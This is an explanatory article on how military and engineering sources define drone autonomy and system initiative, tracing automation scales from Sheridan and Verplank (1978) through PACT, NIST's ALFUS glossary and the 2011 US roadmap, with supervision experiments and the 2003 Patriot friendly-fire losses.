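# System initiative and full autonomy in military terminology: when a drone chooses its own course of action

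## What it means for a drone to decide for itself

A military drone is an aircraft, boat, submarine or land vehicle that carries no crew. Its autonomy is the extent to which it performs its functions without a person directing each one. Engineers began grading autonomy in the 1970s. Armed forces and diplomats have since written their own definitions, which often conflict. In nearly all of them, "decide" is shorthand for software comparing sensor readings with its instructions and sending a command to a motor, a camera or a weapon.

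Consider an armed reconnaissance aircraft with orders to watch a stretch of road for six hours. The flight involves at least six kinds of decision, and they need not all fall to the same party. One plausible division looks like this:

| Decision | Who or what settles it on this flight |
|---|---|
| Keeping level | The autopilot corrects pitch and roll many times a second by a fixed formula |
| Following the route | The autopilot steers through waypoints that staff loaded before take-off |
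| Changing the route | Onboard software detects a storm ahead, works out several detours and flies the one that scores best (engineers call such software a planner) |
| Choosing what to look at | The operator points the camera with a joystick |
| Choosing a target | The operator picks out one truck on the screen |
| Using force | The operator fires after a commander approves |

The question of whether this aircraft is autonomous has no useful yes-or-no answer. A person controls the camera and the weapon remotely, fixed rules keep the aircraft level, and by most definitions it is autonomous when it goes round the storm. Kuptel and Williams (2014) argued that machines are autonomous only in certain functions, such as navigation or fuel management. Their guidance document, *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, from a multinational project led by NATO's transformation command, advised policymakers to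 be extremely cautious with the phrase "autonomous system". They compared it to "radio-enabled", a label that may once have made sense for a vehicle but lost its use when practically every vehicle had a radio.

Some analysts rate aircraft function by function. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), a briefing from the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, rates navigation separately, on a scale that starts with an aircraft holding its place in formation without hitting the ground or its flight lead. At the high end, the aircraft might fly changing tactics and evade threats. Jeffrey Caton, in a paper for the US Army War College, adds that autonomy varies with the mission and its context, so an assessment of a drone on a survey flight may not apply to the same drone over a battlefield.

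### The basic terms

A course of action is a plan or sequence of steps that could accomplish a mission. Military staffs usually prepare several, compare them and recommend one to the commander. For a drone, a course of action might be "approach from the north at low altitude and circle over the bridge", and "bank left five degrees" would be one step in it. A drone can have considerable freedom to choose such steps without having any freedom to choose the plan.

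In ordinary military usage, remote control means that a person at a distance makes the choices and sends them over a link. Engineers sometimes use the term more narrowly. The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines remote control as continuous steering by an operator who watches the vehicle with their own eyes. If the operator relies on images from the vehicle's sensors instead, the glossary uses the term teleoperation.

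An automated system follows rules fixed in advance, so someone who knows the rules can predict its output. It may act entirely alone and still be automated. *Platform Autonomy*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre, puts cruise missiles in this category even when they fly without human contact, because people located the target and decided to destroy it before launch.

An autonomous system receives a goal and selects its own actions to achieve it. According to CEPA's *The Challenges Posed by 21st Century Warfare and Autonomous Systems*, NATO's definition includes an "optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". The operator knows the drone's goal and limits but may not know how it will pursue that goal. Sandia National Laboratories' *What is Autonomy?* instead defines autonomy as machines performing tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as imagery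 analysis. Under that definition, software that sorts photographs for an analyst counts as autonomous, even though it moves nothing and a person may check every result.

*Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* (Annett, Bitterman and Giordano, 2026) distinguishes between "automatic", remote and autonomous systems. The US National Defense University published the essay in March 2026, but it gives the authors' own view and is not doctrine. An automatic system runs a set function when it receives a defined input, and it cannot interpret context beyond its programming; the essay's examples range from mine triggers to missile defence interceptors. In a remote system, a person makes the navigation and targeting choices, even if the aircraft steadies itself or tracks an object. An autonomous system interprets its surroundings and selects actions "without direct human control at the moment of decision",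 and it can produce responses that nobody explicitly programmed.

Annett and colleagues worry that a commander who hears "autonomous" may send a drone into heavy jamming without realising that it depends on a radio link, and that one who hears "remotely operated" may not expect the drone to pick out targets. They concede that real systems are hybrids. For example, a remotely piloted aircraft may navigate by itself in transit, and an autonomous boat may receive new tasks by radio. They want technical documents and briefings to describe each subsystem separately, which is close to what Kuptel and Williams recommended twelve years earlier.

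The scheme has some weaknesses. "Remote" describes where the controlling person is, while "automatic" describes how the output is produced, so the two are not really alternatives. The words "at the moment of decision" leave open whether somebody can call the machine back a second later. The scheme also treats machine learning as central to autonomy, yet ordinary car navigation software need not learn anything to produce a route that nobody stored.

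Military writers often describe a person's role by its relation to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must act or approve before the machine can complete the action. A human on the loop watches the machine proceed and can intervene. When the human is out of the loop, the machine proceeds and nobody is in a position to intervene. Because a person's role can differ between functions, a writer using these phrases also needs to say which function they describe. Air & Space Forces Magazine, discussing uncrewed aircraft that would accompany crewed ones, places people on the loop for the uncrewed aircraft's operations, in contrast to today's remotely piloted aircraft. But the flight lead or mission commander would still have to consent to any use of weapons, which puts that person in the loop for firing.

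In The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, the columnist Joey Gagnard argues that a commander who is out of the loop can delegate control to a machine and still keep command, including responsibility for the result. The delegated task might be to find the enemy within a defined area or, where no civilians are present, to find and destroy targets there. This is an opinion about how command should work, and it leaves open how well a commander can foresee what the machine will do.

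### Who starts it, who can stop it, who wrote it down

Much of the confusion comes from using "autonomous" to answer three separate questions: who starts an action, who can stop it, and who wrote down the possible actions beforehand.

Landing a drone shows how the first two differ. *Cooperative interface of a swarm of UAVs* (2008) describes three modes for the task. The operator may fly the landing, the vehicle may land with no possibility of intervention, or the vehicle may land while the operator can still disconnect the autopilot and take over. The vehicle could fly the same approach with or without that veto, so an observer would see no difference unless something went wrong.

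Stopping a drone is also more complicated in the air than on the ground. NIST's glossary defines an emergency stop as a command that cuts power to all moving functions, and notes that an aircraft may be able to use it only on the ground. Stopping a drone in flight therefore means having it follow a procedure explicitly designed in advance, such as circling or returning home.

Two actions that the reconnaissance aircraft starts itself are hard to rank on a single scale from less to more autonomous. In the first, it loses its radio link and, after thirty seconds of silence, climbs and returns to base. The operator cannot stop it because the link is down, but engineers specified the whole response in advance, including the altitude. In the second, the aircraft flies around the storm. The operator can cancel this detour, but nobody specified it beforehand.

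Published definitions disagree on how much it matters who wrote the options or rules a drone follows. The National Academies' *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) described "intelligent autonomy" software as making decisions given a set of planned, "generally automated" options, but did not make clear whether people or another program drew up those options. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, uses "delegated autonomy" for a process that follows set direction and rules in the absence of input. If those rules are fixed, the definition proposed by Kuptel and Williams would class the process as automated rather than autonomous.

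The power to make a plan is also separate from the power to carry it out. At level 3 of the scale in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), software develops courses of action for the whole mission and presents them to people for approval. At level 4 it develops and executes them, and reports afterwards. The planning could be equally good at both levels. Level 3 software can already act on its own plans for dealing with faults and risks, so it has the initiative there. The scale calls level 4 "Full Automation", but the Mitchell Institute's ratings use the same term for level 3, one step below "Semi-autonomous", so readers can learn very little from the label alone.

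A drone can take the initiative in supervised operation, in which the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or redirect it in time. Suppose a helicopter crosses the path of the reconnaissance aircraft. Onboard software detects it and begins a climbing turn at once, without an order. The operator sees the turn on the display and can let it continue or take the controls. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes both software that avoids a collision without waiting for permission and people who can take authority back in an emergency.

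The condition "in time" is hard to meet. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a missile defence system that the operator can override until a critical time limit, after which the system acts by itself. The operator can therefore lose the ability to intervene in the middle of an engagement. Supervision can also weaken when one person watches many machines. Researchers measure how long a machine can go without attention, which they call neglect time, and how long each intervention takes. Barnes and colleagues point out that these figures help only if operators can schedule their attention, and combat is usually too volatile for that.

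Full autonomy is harder to define. Broadly, the machine receives a goal and decides for itself which tasks to carry out, but definitions differ on whether a person may still intervene. Under NIST's definition, the vehicle accomplishes its mission "within a defined scope, without human intervention" while adapting to conditions, which leaves open whether a person could have intervened.

### Where "system initiative" comes from

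System initiative, taken literally, means that the machine starts an action because of what it senses, without an order for that particular action. The idea is common in military writing, but the term is not standard, and no military glossary appears to define it.

NIST's terminology, to which army, navy, air force and industry specialists all contributed, has no entry for "system initiative". It does define a vehicle under remote control as one that "takes no initiative" and relies on continuous or nearly continuous input from its operator. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) repeated that definition twelve years later. Barnes and colleagues come closer to the term when they write that authority stays with the operator but that circumstances may require the software to take the initiative. They note that the Army encourages soldiers to do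 the same as long as they understand the intent of their orders. However, they call the arrangement "mixed initiative", in which either the operator or the machine may start an action.

"Initiative" is an established term in robotics, with a fairly exact meaning. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) describes a robot with two modes. In one, the operator drives it with a joystick. In the other, the operator clicks a point on a map, and the robot plans and follows a path there. Under "human-initiative" control, only the operator may switch between the modes, while under "mixed-initiative" control the robot may switch as well. The paper quotes a definition under which initiative can range from low-level control of the robot's motion to setting the mission's goals, and is mixed only if each side has authority to step in and seize control.

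Most working systems sit near the bottom of that range. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) reviewed earlier robots and found that they often had only limited initiative within a mode chosen beforehand, and that they often acted in reaction to sensor input, for example to prevent a collision. A machine that swerves away from a wall has taken the initiative in this sense, because the word refers only to who started the action, regardless of how much reasoning went into it. The word can also confuse soldiers, who usually use "the initiative" to mean forcing an enemy to react.

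### How much authority a definition has

The documents that define these terms differ greatly in authority. Doctrine is what an armed force officially teaches about how it conducts operations. Commanders treat it as authoritative but may use judgement in applying it. A policy directive is an instruction from a department's leadership that binds the organisations under it. The best-known directive in this field, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human input. It concerns weapons, so it does not settle what to call an unarmed drone that chooses its own route.

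A technical standard records what engineers have agreed to call things, or how they have agreed to build and test them. It becomes binding when a contract or regulation cites it. A working group of volunteers from government agencies and their contractors wrote the NIST glossary by consensus. The group first met in July 2003 and aimed its first version at the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme. The glossary could spread without any commander ordering its use. Three standards from ASTM, a standards body, then adopted its terms or drew heavily on them: one for search and rescue robots, one for unmanned aircraft and one for undersea vehicles.

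Research reports and essays are not binding, even when they come from a military institution. The report by Barnes and colleagues opens with a notice that its findings are not an official Army position unless other authorised documents make them so. Kuptel and Williams offered their text as a recommendation to nations and international organisations. The 2026 essay by Annett and colleagues ends with a disclaimer similar to the Barnes report's. Its first recommendation is that the Pentagon establish a standard lexicon and write it into joint doctrine, acquisition documents and training materials.

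## The first scales of who starts an action, 1978 to 2005

The most widely copied scale of automation came from work on underwater robots. Commercial divers were dying in the North Sea in the 1970s. Remotely operated vehicles could go deeper than divers, but their operators struggled with murky pictures and delayed signals. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had no fully autonomous robot that could handle jobs that differed every time, so they favoured supervisory control, in which a computer on the machine handles short stretches of work while a person monitors it, reprograms it or takes over.

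T. L. Brooks, a student at MIT, was building a system of this kind called SUPERMAN. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided a mechanical arm to the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and then entered a sequence of commands to grip, turn and pull. If pulling took more than a set force, the nut was still attached, so the program looped back and turned it again. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button. The computer might repeat the turn many times without waiting for the operator's approval, but a person had started the job and written every step.

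Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed this field and proposed ten levels of automation. Later writers usually quote them in a shortened form:

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
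| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Objecting in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Waiting for news |
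| 10 | Decides everything and acts | Nothing |

From level 6 upward, the machine no longer waits for approval. If the reconnaissance aircraft finds a storm on its route, at level 5 it displays a detour but does not fly it until the operator accepts, so its designers also have to specify what it does if nobody answers. At level 6 it displays the detour with a countdown of, say, ten seconds, and turns when the countdown ends. At level 7 it turns without waiting and then reports the change to the operator.

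System initiative therefore begins at level 6. Below level 6, the computer can propose an action, but a person has to turn the proposal into an action. The levels above 7 differ from level 7 only in what the person learns afterwards, so a drone at level 9 need not be more capable than one at level 7.

Most levels of the scale apply to a task that somebody has already assigned, so the scale is of little use for describing who sets the task. The original wording of level 10 was an exception, because the computer did the whole job if it decided that the job should be done. Shortened versions usually omit that condition, although it is the one most relevant to a drone that chooses its own missions. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

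### Four functions instead of one

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four functions. The first is acquiring information, for example by pointing a camera and recording images. The second is analysing it, for example by estimating where a vehicle is heading. The third is choosing a course of action, and the fourth is carrying it out. A designer can give each function its own level of automation, from low to high.

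The reconnaissance aircraft shows why this helps. Suppose its software continuously scans a road, marks every moving vehicle and predicts each one's route, while the operator alone decides which to follow. Sensing and analysis are highly automated, the decision is manual, and the autopilot flies the turns needed to carry it out. An analyst could defend several different numbers for this aircraft on the 1978 scale.

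Parasuraman and colleagues wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They were cautious because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Barnes and colleagues use the model to support a rule of thumb that filtering information is a good candidate for automation, while choosing an action with important consequences usually requires human oversight.

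The rule is sensible, but the functions affect each other. If the analysis software labels a truck as hostile and hides the pictures that led to the label, the operator has little basis for deciding otherwise. The third function can therefore involve very little human judgement even when its level of automation is low.

### Consent, exception and the pilot's contract

Two phrases from this period explain the difference between levels 5 and 6 more clearly than the level numbers. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval, so it does nothing if the operator is distracted. Under management by exception, it acts unless a person objects, so a distracted operator won't stop it. Researchers also use "exception" for level 7, where the person can only correct what the machine has already done. The difference may be small for a label on a map, but not for a missile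 launch.

British defence researchers built the distinction into a scale for fast-jet cockpits around the turn of the century. They called it Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks, or PACT. It has six levels:

| PACT level | The computer's part | The pilot's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Commanded | None | Does the task |
| 1, At call | Advises only on request | Asks, decides and acts |
| 2, Advisory | Advises unprompted | Decides and acts |
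| 3, In support | Advises, and acts if authorised | Authorises the action |
| 4, Direct support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Revokes it if necessary |
| 5, Automatic | Acts by itself | Can interrupt |

PACT level 3 is management by consent, and level 4 is management by exception. Between levels 1 and 2, the computer goes from answering questions to offering advice unasked, so PACT records a small kind of initiative well before the computer has any power to act. This step has no clear counterpart in the shortened Sheridan and Verplank list, which leaves out whether the person asked for the options. At the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, level 10, the computer ignores the person, whereas a pilot can still intervene at PACT's top level, 5.

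PACT applies to each task separately, so a pilot could set defensive flares at level 4 and keep weapons at level 0 on the same flight. The pilot agrees the settings beforehand, in what the designers called a contract. Barnes and colleagues describe the same kind of contract in adaptive systems, where software takes over functions during an overload or emergency and returns them afterwards. The operator makes the contract before the mission, and it determines whose decision takes precedence. This gives the operator real authority over the arrangement, although they exercise much of it on the ground, before they know what will happen in flight.

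### NIST's three axes

By 2003 the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Science Board, the Army Maneuver Support Center, a Pentagon joint programme office and NIST had each described levels of autonomy, and NASA was working on levels for a crewed spacecraft. NIST's working group on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) set out to reconcile these scales. At its second workshop, in September 2003, the group decided to settle the vocabulary before the levels, and it published the first full version of its glossary in January 2004.

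The revised edition of September 2004 defines four modes of operation. Two of them, remote control and teleoperation, differ in initiative as well as in what the operator sees. A remotely controlled vehicle takes no initiative, while a teleoperated one "may take limited initiative" in reaching "incremental goals" that the operator assigns, such as the next waypoint. It might correct for a crosswind on the way there.

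In a semi-autonomous vehicle, the operator, the vehicle or both plan and conduct the mission, with "various levels" of interaction between them. This definition covers almost everything between joystick control and unattended flight. Neither it nor the definition of full autonomy mentions initiative, although the vehicles they cover have the most opportunity to take it.

The 2004 definition of full autonomy, a mission accomplished without human intervention, would also cover a drone that flew a stored route, took photographs at stored points and landed. Most definitions would class such a drone as automated. The 2008 edition partly addressed this by requiring the vehicle to adapt to conditions.

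The glossary's definition of "intervention" adds another complication. It refers to an unanticipated input, when extenuating circumstances force a person to step into behaviour that is normally fully autonomous. A planned input counts as "interaction". If a drone always pauses at a known point for a commander's approval, the approval is arguably interaction, so a lawyer or salesman could try to call the drone fully autonomous. The separate entry for "autonomous" is even looser, covering any vehicle that receives a mission from a person and completes it with or without further interaction.

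The working group sorted that interaction by the level of detail at which the person steps in. The person steers a human-operated vehicle, helps a human-assisted one with the details of a task plan, gives whole tasks to a human-delegated one, and monitors the mission of a human-supervised one. Three of these labels reappeared in the Pentagon's four-level scale of 2011.

The group chose three axes for the autonomy levels: mission complexity, environmental difficulty, and the level of human-robot interaction. Later versions reversed the third axis and called it human independence, so that a high score means little reliance on people. A detailed model would hold the many measurements on each axis, and a summary model would reduce them to a single number on a scale up to 10.

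The reduction to one number causes trouble. Suppose an assessor scores the same reconnaissance drone on two missions and takes a simple average. The scores are invented, and a different formula would give different totals:

| Axis | Photographing flat farmland alone | Searching a defended valley under close steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | 2 | 5 |
| Environmental difficulty | 1 | 6 |
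| Human independence | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 4 |

The drone is at "level 4" both times. Over the farmland, losing the radio link would barely affect the drone, but over the valley it would lose the steering it depends on. A commander who saw only the average would not know this. The average can also rise when the division of labour between the software and the operator stays the same. If the drone repeats the farmland job in mountain winds that raise environmental difficulty from 1 to 7, its average goes from 4 to 6.

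Weighting the axes differently would not remove the problem, because task difficulty and independence can offset each other in any single score. Reporting the three scores separately would avoid this, but the axes would still leave out who wrote the possible actions and whether a person can veto one in time.

In the 2004 glossary, the working group also left for later the question of whether commands from another machine should count as outside intervention. This matters for groups of drones. A team may be fully autonomous while its members are not, since a drone that takes orders from a lead drone is not acting independently.

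### What happens when one person supervises several drones

All these scales describe a person's formal role. Whether people can perform that role has to be tested by experiment, and researchers had reason to doubt it early on. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described new jobs in which automation left operators with much responsibility but little to do. Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants where designers considered operators unreliable and tried to remove them, yet still expected a person to take over in abnormal conditions. That person would then have to handle the hardest situations with little recent practice.

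Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) ran an early test with drones. Twelve participants each controlled one, two or four simulated aircraft in a search for targets, working manually, by consent or by exception. The software's advice was always right for some participants and right 95 per cent of the time for others, and they did not know which applied to them. Participants performed clearly better by consent than manually or by exception. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, attribute this result to manual control's failure to relieve the workload and exception's failure to keep operators sufficiently involved.

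That simulation is more than twenty years old and had only twelve participants, so it cannot settle which arrangement is better today. Later experiments also complicated its result. At MIT, Cummings and Mitchell gave operators four highly autonomous simulated drones, a list of targets to destroy and a time limit. Operators using management by exception performed best on several measures but also showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it properly. Another form of help backfired because operators who received explicit recommendations from the software and could negotiate delays in arrival times fixated on perfecting the whole schedule.

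A simple estimate of how many drones one person can manage combines neglect time with interaction time, the length of each intervention:

number of drones = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can handle five drones, attending to the other four while the first flies alone. This assumes that the operator turns to each drone as soon as it needs help. If the operator takes another minute to notice, each drone takes up two minutes instead of one, and the operator can handle only three.

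*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* applied this reasoning to a simulation. Including waiting times reduced the predicted number of drones an operator could control by up to 67 per cent, and the main source of delay was operators losing track of the situation. This cut predicted capacity by 36 per cent even in a highly automated system run by exception, which should shorten the queue for the operator's attention. These are model estimates, but they suggest that operators still have to work to understand what the drones are doing even without the approval step.

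Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, examined a proposal for air traffic control that would let aircraft choose more of their own flight paths while controllers managed only the exceptions. They briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on the rules of the future system and had them work through problems that might arise in it. If controllers stepped in early, they could hardly justify it because nothing had yet gone wrong, but if they waited for clear evidence, they had little time left to fix the problem. A drone operator who has a limited time to veto an action faces the same difficulty, however long that time is.

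Rebensky and colleagues returned to the comparison of consent and exception with more people. Of 49 participants who finished, they analysed 41, most of whom had no drone experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a series of five-minute missions to find soldiers and mark them as friendly, enemy or neutral, so that a convoy could take a safe route. The drones flew themselves. What changed between missions was who labelled the targets:

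- In the manual condition, the participant labelled every target the drones found.
- In the advice condition, the software suggested a label and the participant entered one.
- In the consent condition, the software filled in a label and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- In the veto condition, the software labelled and confirmed the target, and the participant could change it afterwards.

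Participants identified more targets correctly under consent and veto than under the other two conditions, with less stress and a lower workload. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of these three measures, so the trial did not reproduce the advantage Ruff found for consent. The software's mistakes in each mission included two wrong labels and two targets that the drones missed. Participants handled these mistakes worst under veto, where they left the highest share of wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest missed targets.

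The equal scores could therefore hide poor supervision. The software correctly labelled 22 of the 24 targets the drones found, so a participant who did nothing under veto would still have got those 22 right. Participants chose the wrong convoy route four times in the manual condition, never with advice, once with consent and twice with veto, but these counts are too small to rank the arrangements.

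The study has other limits as a guide to combat. Its "veto" is Sheridan and Verplank's level 7, since the software confirmed the label before the participant could object. A few clicks could correct a wrong label. The researchers also removed six people as outliers because of extreme scores on trust or distrust, and these may have been the people likely to use a veto too little or too much.

### Sharing the initiative

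Mixed initiative is an obvious alternative if consent is slow and exception lets errors through. Barnes and colleagues, who reviewed experiments on it, distinguish it from adaptive systems and adjustable autonomy. In adaptive systems, an event such as an overload triggers the transfer of functions to software. In adjustable autonomy, the operator decides during the mission to hand something over, and may call a "play", a tactical solution that programmers prepared in advance. Mixed initiative can include both, but its central idea is that people and software share decisions in real time.

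Some experiments used RoboLeader, software that supervised several vehicles under a human operator. In the convoy studies, participants monitored a ground robot, a drone and a crewed vehicle while looking for threats around their own vehicle. When something unexpected happened, RoboLeader suggested a new route. Participants were less likely to follow bad suggestions when they received a short explanation of the software's reasoning, but unnecessary information made their performance worse. Gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in their own attention also affected results, so the reviewers recommended tailoring training to the individual.

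In another experiment, Mercado and colleagues (2016) simulated a simplified base defence with air, ground and sea drones. In each of 24 scenarios, the software showed two courses of action and marked the one it preferred. Given the available information, the preferred course was the right choice in 63 per cent of scenarios, and the alternative was right in the rest. The display had three levels of detail. The lowest showed only the plan, the next added the reasoning behind it, and the highest added predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

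As the display showed more information, participants accepted fewer bad plans and rejected fewer good ones, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. In a follow-up that isolated the uncertainty information, most of the benefit came from rejecting the software's plan when the other plan was correct. Uncertainty information brought no clear advantage with a small robot accompanying an infantry squad, although explanations of the robot's reasoning raised trust in one study and predictions improved awareness and trust in another.

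In the route and base-defence studies, the software could make proposals on its own initiative, but the operator chose. This is management by consent with better explanations, so the studies provide little evidence about machines that act first. The squad robot came nearer to shared initiative because it adapted to the squad's tactics by itself and had to respond quickly, although soldiers made the final decisions. Barnes and colleagues saw great promise in the approach but wanted more research before armed forces adopted it widely. They also acknowledged that waiting for a person to agree may be impractical in a fast-changing situation.

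### Approval without control: Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its crew has a role similar to a drone supervisor's. Software tracks objects on radar, classifies them and recommends which to engage. In one mode an operator must authorise each launch, and in another the system fires unless the operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the two crew of a British Tornado in March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 in April.

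In May 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The aircraft was returning to Kuwait when the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew checked for a friendly identification signal and received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide and launched in self-defence.

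The inquiry found several causes for what happened in that minute. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and to trust the system. The battery was also waiting for communications equipment, so its crew lacked the wider air picture that might have shown a friendly aircraft returning. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters' network. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

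The launch ranks no higher than level 5 on the 1978 scale because a human decided to fire. But that decision provided little independent protection, since the crew relied mainly on the software's own classification, which the absence of a friendly signal seemed to confirm. The four-function model better describes the failure, in which automated analysis had largely settled a decision that formally remained human.

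US Central Command investigated the F/A-18's loss and concluded that a Patriot crew had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, then examined the system's overall performance. In January 2005 it reported that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The Board also counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and roughly 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. Misclassifying just one sortie in 10,000 would have produced about four false alarms.

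The board called for more operator involvement and control. It also recognised that the Army had accepted so much automation because the design suited heavy missile attacks, in which a crew would have little time to examine each track.

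## From four levels of autonomy to their rejection in the United States, 2005 to 2016

In 2005 a committee of the National Academies studied drones for the US Navy and compared the autonomy scales used by American programmes. The team behind the X-45, an experimental combat drone built by Boeing, had four levels. At level 1, manual operation, a person directed every mission function, although the aircraft still flew itself. Level 2 was management by consent and level 3 was management by exception. The description of level 4, "Fully Autonomous", repeated part of level 3 but left out the operator's power to override the system. Designers could therefore raise a drone from level 3 to level 4 just by removing the operator's veto, without improving its software.

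The Army's scale for its Future Combat Systems programme had ten levels, based mostly on how well a ground vehicle coped with its surroundings. At level 3 the vehicle followed a path planned for it, at level 5 it planned around hazards, and at level 8 it shared data with similar vehicles. The entry for level 10 was inconsistent, because one column specified "operator oversight" while the example beside it described a mission with no supervision.

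The committee accepted that levels were useful for comparing systems but concluded that no single number could fully describe a system, because each activity in a mission may have its own degree of autonomy. It proposed measuring the complexity of the mission separately from the share of the work that the machine does without direct human control. For example, a thermostat does a trivial job with complete autonomy, while a crewed fighter does complex work with little autonomy. When the committee plotted existing drones on these two measures, several fell close to a diagonal line, and it suspected that their designers had assumed autonomy and complexity must rise together. Despite its criticism of single numbers, the committee then multiplied the two measures into one "mission autonomy" score out of 10.

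Neither the X-45 scale nor the Army's had a level for mixed initiative. The phrase appears in the committee's study in the name of an Office of Naval Research programme, Risk-Aware, Mixed-Initiative Dynamic Replanning, which was part of research on changing a drone's mission plan after unexpected events. The name shows that the Navy was paying for work on mixed initiative, but it is not evidence that the Navy had a scale with a separate level for it.

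### The roadmap of 2011

Grabowski and Rajkowski (2013), in *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy*, reviewed more than 100 planning documents from the Pentagon, the armed services and other federal agencies for MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government. They found that before 2011 planners mostly used "autonomy" loosely to describe robots that were getting better. The Army defined "robot" in 2009, and in 2010 the Air Force listed some attributes of autonomous systems without defining the term. The first concerted attempt to explain autonomy came in the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*, a 25-year plan for drones in the air, on land and at sea.

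The department hoped that more autonomy would let fewer people do the same work. The Air Force was expanding towards 65 combat air patrols, which keep drones flying around the clock, and calculated that it needed 1,750 pilots to sustain them.

The roadmap first distinguishes automatic systems from autonomous ones. An automatic system can steer itself along a path it is given and correct for small disturbances, but it cannot "define the path according to some given goal". An autonomous system chooses its own behaviour to reach a goal that people set. An autopilot that holds the reconnaissance aircraft on a line between two stored waypoints in a crosswind is automatic, while software that receives the instruction "keep the bridge in view" and works out where to fly is autonomous. An autonomous system does not have to use machine learning. People write and test the initial rules, and a system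 that learns may later modify its strategies.

Three pages later, the roadmap prints a table of four levels, which it calls the most commonly referenced description of autonomy. The contrast between automatic and autonomous systems was about who works out the path. The table is more concerned with who may start an action:

| Level | What the machine may do | Who may start an action |
|---|---|---|
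| 1, Human operated | Display information about what it senses, but control nothing | A person |
| 2, Human delegated | Run functions such as engine control or an autopilot | A person, by switching the function on |
| 3, Human supervised | Carry out a wide variety of activities under a person's general permission or direction | A person or the machine, but the machine only within its current tasks |
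| 4, Fully autonomous | Turn goals into tasks and perform them | The machine, in pursuit of goals that people set |

### The difference between the top two levels

System initiative begins at level 3, human supervised. The person and the machine can both start behaviours in response to sensor data, but the machine may do so "only if within the scope of its currently directed tasks". At level 4, fully autonomous, the machine "receives goals from humans and translates them into tasks". The important difference is that a level 4 drone can create its own tasks, whereas a level 3 drone can start an action that nobody ordered only if the action serves a task somebody gave it.

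Suppose the reconnaissance aircraft is assigned to film a road, and its camera shows a truck turning off onto a farm track. At level 3, the aircraft may zoom in on the truck or descend below a cloud that blocks its view without being ordered to. Following the truck across the fields is outside its task, so it must report the truck and wait for a new task. At level 4, staff might give the aircraft the goal of finding out how supplies reach a village. Its software could decide to film the road in the morning, follow the truck at noon and inspect a river crossing in the afternoon, although nobody assigned any of these tasks.

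A person still chose the goal for the roadmap's fully autonomous drone. The drone therefore had less freedom than the computer at level 10 of Sheridan and Verplank's original scale, which decided whether to do the job.

The boundary also depends on how a commander words the order. If the order is "track any vehicle that uses this road", following the truck falls within the task and a level 3 drone may do it. Because the table does not define "task" or "goal", staff could call a broader order, such as "find the enemy's supply route", either one, and the same software could then count as level 3 or level 4. To classify a drone on this scale, an analyst has to know what orders it will receive as well as what its software can do.

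The names of the levels don't reliably indicate whether a person can intervene. The definition of level 3, "human supervised", requires only that a person has given the machine permission or direction. It includes no veto or time limit, although the name suggests that a person watches the machine and can stop it in time. Under the definition of level 4, a person could still step in during an emergency or change the goals, though perhaps only after "significant time delays". Full autonomy in the roadmap is therefore compatible with human intervention, whereas on the X-45 scale the loss of the override made a drone fully autonomous.

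The Pentagon also defines the terms it shares with NIST differently. NIST would classify a drone that is told to film a road and handles the details itself as human-delegated, because people give it whole tasks. Under the roadmap, the same drone would probably be human supervised, because the delegated level covers low-level automation that a person has to switch on or off.

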